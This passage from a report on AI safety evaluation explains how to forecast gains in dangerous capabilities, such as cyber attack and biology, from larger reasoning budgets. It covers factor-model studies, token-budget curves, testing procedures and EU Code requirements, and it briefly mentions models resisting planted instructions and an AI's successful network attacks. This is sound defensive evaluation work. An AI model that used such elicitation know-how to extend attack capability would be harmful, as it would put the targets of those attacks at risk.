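A wrong loading can do more damage. If nobody has tested any model at both budgets in the missing domain, the developer has to estimate the loading from differences between models, as the common-shift model allows. In Shanghai AI Lab's results, for example, scaling Qwen3-8B's gain on GPQA Diamond by the ratio of the gaps between the two Qwen models would give a forecast of 0.51 × 0.37/0.34, or 0.55 logits, for WMDP biology, where the actual gain was 0.09. This forecast overstated the risk, but the same method would understate it in a domain where longer reasoning helps unusually strongly.

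### The worst of several domains

Suppose the developer has five untested domains, each with a forecast of 45 per cent, and that their remainders are independent. On average, the largest remainder is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.35 logits, which would give that domain a success rate of about 54 per cent. If the developer regards a model as dangerous at 50 per cent, every forecast is below the threshold, but there is a 77 per cent chance that the actual success rate reaches it in at least one domain.

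| Untested domains | Largest remainder, on average (logits) | Success rate in that domain | Chance that at least one domain passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 49% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 54% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 57% | 95% |

The forecasts would look accurate on average even if one domain's result were well above its forecast, because the average of five independent remainders has a standard deviation of only 0.13 logits. To be 95 per cent sure that no domain exceeds its upper limit, the developer would have to set each limit 0.70 logits above the forecast, which here means a limit of 62 per cent.

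Remainders in related domains, such as cyber attack and coding, are probably correlated. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the largest of five remainders would exceed their average by 0.25 logits instead of 0.35. But the average would be less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.23 logits instead of 0.13.

### Early forecasts of the gain from written reasoning

Researchers were forecasting gains from written reasoning before reasoning models existed. A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size or the computation used to train it. Fitting one normally requires training a series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 models that other people had already released.

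They first reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to three principal components, which together captured about 97 per cent of the variance. The first alone captured nearly 80 per cent. If S stands for a model's position on the three components, their equation for a new test is

logit of accuracy = β · S + α

where β contains one weight for each component. To forecast the effect of written reasoning on GSM8K, the test of school arithmetic, they fitted the equation twice, once to scores from direct answers and once to scores from answers with written steps. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the gain:

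gain = (β*ᵣ* − β*ᵈ*) · S + (α*ᵣ* − α*ᵈ*)

Here *r* marks answers given with reasoning and *d* marks direct answers. The gain therefore depends on the model's starting abilities, whereas with a single loading, it would be a fixed multiple of the general gain.

Ruan and colleagues left GSM8K out of the benchmarks used to calculate S, fitted the equations to 47 weaker models and predicted the GSM8K scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate both with and without written reasoning, and more reliable than predictions based on model size or training computation. Written reasoning helped more as models became more capable, especially in general knowledge and programming. The added benefit of taking a vote among five written solutions grew much less with ability. A chosen set of 12 models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, which is useful when each extra model has to be run at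 a large budget.

The researchers also published forecasts for future models in May 2024 and checked them that September. The forecasts held up for 20 new models on tasks where ability had once seemed to appear suddenly. In another test, they predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from much weaker models, but they had only one or two models left to check the forecast on each agent benchmark.

This method forecasts a stronger model's gain on a test from weaker models' gains on the same test. It does not forecast the gain in cyber attack from the gain in mathematics. A developer could apply it to cyber attack by running a dozen older models at the full budget, but weak models gain little in that domain, so the developer would have to extrapolate well beyond the data. The 2024 models also had no training in long reasoning, and the comparison was between writing no steps and writing a few.

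### How well factor models predict newer models

More recent studies have predicted missing scores across many domains. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible combinations. Its program, BenchPress, converts percentages to logits and predicts each missing score from the model's average, the benchmark's average and two further factors. When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. Guessing each benchmark's average gave an error of 10 points or more.

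Another test covered 27 models, using only data from earlier releases. With one known score for the new model, the median error was 9.2 points. It fell to 4.8 with five known scores and to 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement comes from counting the known scores as predictions with no error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest of the 15 errors on hidden scores. The 4.6-point figure is a better guide because it covers only hidden scores.

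An error of that size matters more at the low scores typical of dangerous tasks. A rise from 50 to 54.6 per cent is 0.18 logits, but a rise from 10 to 14.6 per cent is 0.43, which is more than many models in GIM gained from low to medium thinking.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all the other benchmarks in the same category as the one being predicted, such as all the other mathematics tests, the prediction error did not change detectably. It did increase when they removed closely correlated benchmarks, regardless of category. This is good evidence that results in one subject help predict results in another, at least for differences between models.

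Zhu compares one factor with several more strictly. Four of the study's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, including office tasks and customer service. Across these four, the average of a model's other eleven scores explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The advantage of three factors was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. When predicting one work benchmark, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors. Leaving out all four would better match the problem of predicting an untested domain, and would probably make the forecasts worse.

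In a similar contest on unfamiliar benchmarks, Kearns found that his structured model predicted better than the method of Ruan and colleagues.

Forecasts can also go out of date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the highest scores models could be expected to reach with a given amount of training computation. They fitted these limits to older models and counted how many newer ones exceeded them. On four of six tasks, the share of newer models above the limit was within two percentage points of what they expected. In mathematics, the limit kept rising with newer models.

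*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives a more direct warning. It used a language model as a judge to compare pairs of transcripts from nearly solved benchmarks and predict which models were more capable. The method usually worked for models released half a year later, but it failed in early 2025, when judges calibrated before reasoning models existed underestimated them. This failure is another reason to re-estimate loadings after a major change in training.

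None of these studies tests predictions of how much a larger budget will raise a model's score in a given domain, which is what a developer needs to know. They predict how one model's scores compare with another's. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept a single setting for each model so that near-duplicates would not make prediction too easy, but this also removed differences in budget from the data. Epoch AI's rule of keeping the best score has the same effect. A method could therefore predict scores at ordinary settings very well and still miss a domain where a larger budget makes an unusual difference.

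### How far a general index can replace separate tests

The main argument for a general index is that testing models directly is slow and expensive. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that evaluating a model can take several days and cost thousands of dollars. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that studies with people that measure how much a model helps them do harm can take months, while new models appear within weeks. It proposes reusing results from older models to forecast the danger from newer ones.

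An index is most useful for identifying models that are far from dangerous. METR uses scores this way in a sample safety policy. A developer does not yet need the fuller safety measures if its models score below a general capability threshold and below separate thresholds for early signs of hazard. The developer must also check that the models have no special training on biological data. The policy sets the thresholds low because simple benchmarks measure dangerous abilities only approximately.

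The rule's result depends on the reasoning budget used for the index, because a model may fall below the threshold with short reasoning and above it with long reasoning. The sample policy allows written reasoning and voting among several answers "where appropriate". Running the general tests at the full budget every time would be safer, and it is affordable because they are the cheaper tests.

The argument against relying on an index is that danger may come from the part of a domain's performance that the index does not capture. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends different predictors for different risks. It suggests combining graduate-level exams with a test of how reliably the model follows instructions for biology, and programming tests with exploit-writing tasks for cyberattacks. It does not test these proposals, but thinking has a small effect on biology recall and a large one on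 programming, which supports using separate predictors for gains.

Safety scores are particularly hard to predict from a general index. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the benchmark that best predicted each of the others. The median correlation with the best predictor was 0.97, but the correlation for a suite of safety tests was 0.62, the lowest of all. The median is inflated because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and searching more than a hundred benchmarks produces some high correlations by chance. The same search could also have inflated the safety figure, which makes its low value more notable.

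Developers can therefore use a general index to decide that a weak model needs no further testing, provided they measure the index at full budget and leave a wide margin, but they cannot use it to establish that a strong model is safe in a particular domain.

### A testing procedure

The developer should first run one test at full budget for each factor that might improve separately. The results so far suggest at least four capability tests, covering mathematics or coding, search with feedback (such as capture-the-flag tasks), recall, and laboratory troubleshooting. Safety needs its own tests, including separate ones for refusing openly harmful requests and resisting planted instructions, because longer reasoning affected these two differently. The developer can then forecast performance on a long network attack from the gain on capture-the-flag tasks, which resemble such an attack more closely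 than mathematics does.

Token budgets have to match across domains and models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets and stating the rest of the method, including whether models get feedback and how the tokens are divided among runs. That division can change the result. On HealthBench, ten short runs beat one long run once the total exceeded about 23,000 tokens. The threshold was about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and between 5 and 10 million on Terminal-Bench.

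A curve of scores against budget is more useful than a single score, and it need not cost more, because one long run also gives the result at every smaller limit. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steep the curve still is at the end:

slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit)/log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 37 per cent at 5 million tokens and 40 per cent at 10 million, its score is rising by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The score at 10 million is then a lower bound on what the model can do.

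A curve also gives a rough estimate of the budget at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose a model is 1 logit below the threshold and gains 0.4 logits for each tenfold increase in tokens, about the rate on Terminal-Bench. It would need 10^(1/0.4), or roughly 300, times as many tokens to reach the threshold. At 0.8 logits, it would need only 18 times as many. A modest error in the slope can therefore change whether the dangerous budget appears to be within an attacker's reach. The estimate also assumes that the slope stays constant.

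The way runs fail can also help predict whether a larger token budget would improve results. When models were told whether their answers were right, McFadyen and colleagues recorded whether each failed run had used up its tokens or stopped because the model kept repeating the same answer. The shares that ran out of tokens were 39 per cent on Terminal-Bench, 14 on FrontierMath, 8 on Humanity's Last Exam, and 1 or less on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. Ranking the benchmarks by gain per tenfold increase in tokens gives the same order, except that the first two are swapped. Five benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but a developer who sees many runs run out of tokens has a good reason to raise the limit.

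It also helps to record whether a larger budget lets the model solve new tasks or only solve more reliably those it could already solve sometimes. Both raise the average score, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, so newly solvable tasks can matter more than the average suggests.

When the forecast is near a danger threshold, the developer should run the full-budget test rather than rely on the forecast. In the example, the forecast is 45 per cent, but there is a one-in-four chance that the true rate is above 50 per cent. With five untested domains, a reasonable rule is to test any domain where the forecast plus 0.70 logits reaches the threshold.

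Even a short direct test is useful. If tasks are independent and equally difficult, the standard error of a measured success rate is about 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)) logits, where *n* is the number of tasks and *p* the success rate. With 45 tasks and a success rate of 45 per cent, the standard error is about 0.3 logits. Such a test is therefore as informative as the forecast would be if the developer knew the loading and the general gain exactly. Combining the two would reduce the standard error to about 0.21 logits.

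The developer should write down each forecast before running the direct test, because the forecast errors will improve the estimate of the remainder's spread. It should also occasionally test a domain where the forecast is far below the threshold. Otherwise it will never discover forecast errors in the domains it considers safe.

### What the EU Code and company policies require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mentions test-time computation. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so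 far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". One of its principles is that risk assessment should take account of the computing resources available when a model is in use, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them. Its reason is that these resources affect what a model does, for example by changing how well safeguards work. The experiments on planted instructions and tool calls showed such changes in both directions.

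According to the summary of the Code's Appendix 3.2 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the Code must test models with methods at least as good as the state of the art, to avoid underestimating them. Examples include adapting test-time computation, giving the model tools and training it further. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects others to use it.

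The appendix sets no minimum number of tokens. However, GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the AI Security Institute's hardest network had a median cost of $168, which many attackers could afford. A test that stopped much earlier to save money would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to match likely attackers. Neither the principle nor the appendix settles whether a forecast from other domains can replace a full-budget test.

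Company policies are less specific. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing among the elements these policies share. A developer could satisfy that intention with very different budgets.

Reported testing methods also vary between domains. The Future of Life Institute found that reported cyber tests used flexible token limits, while tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks gave results for five attempts. Both methods adapt test-time computation, but longer runs and repeated attempts help on different tasks. A developer who used one method for cyber attack and the other for biology therefore could not tell from the results which danger grows faster with a larger budget.
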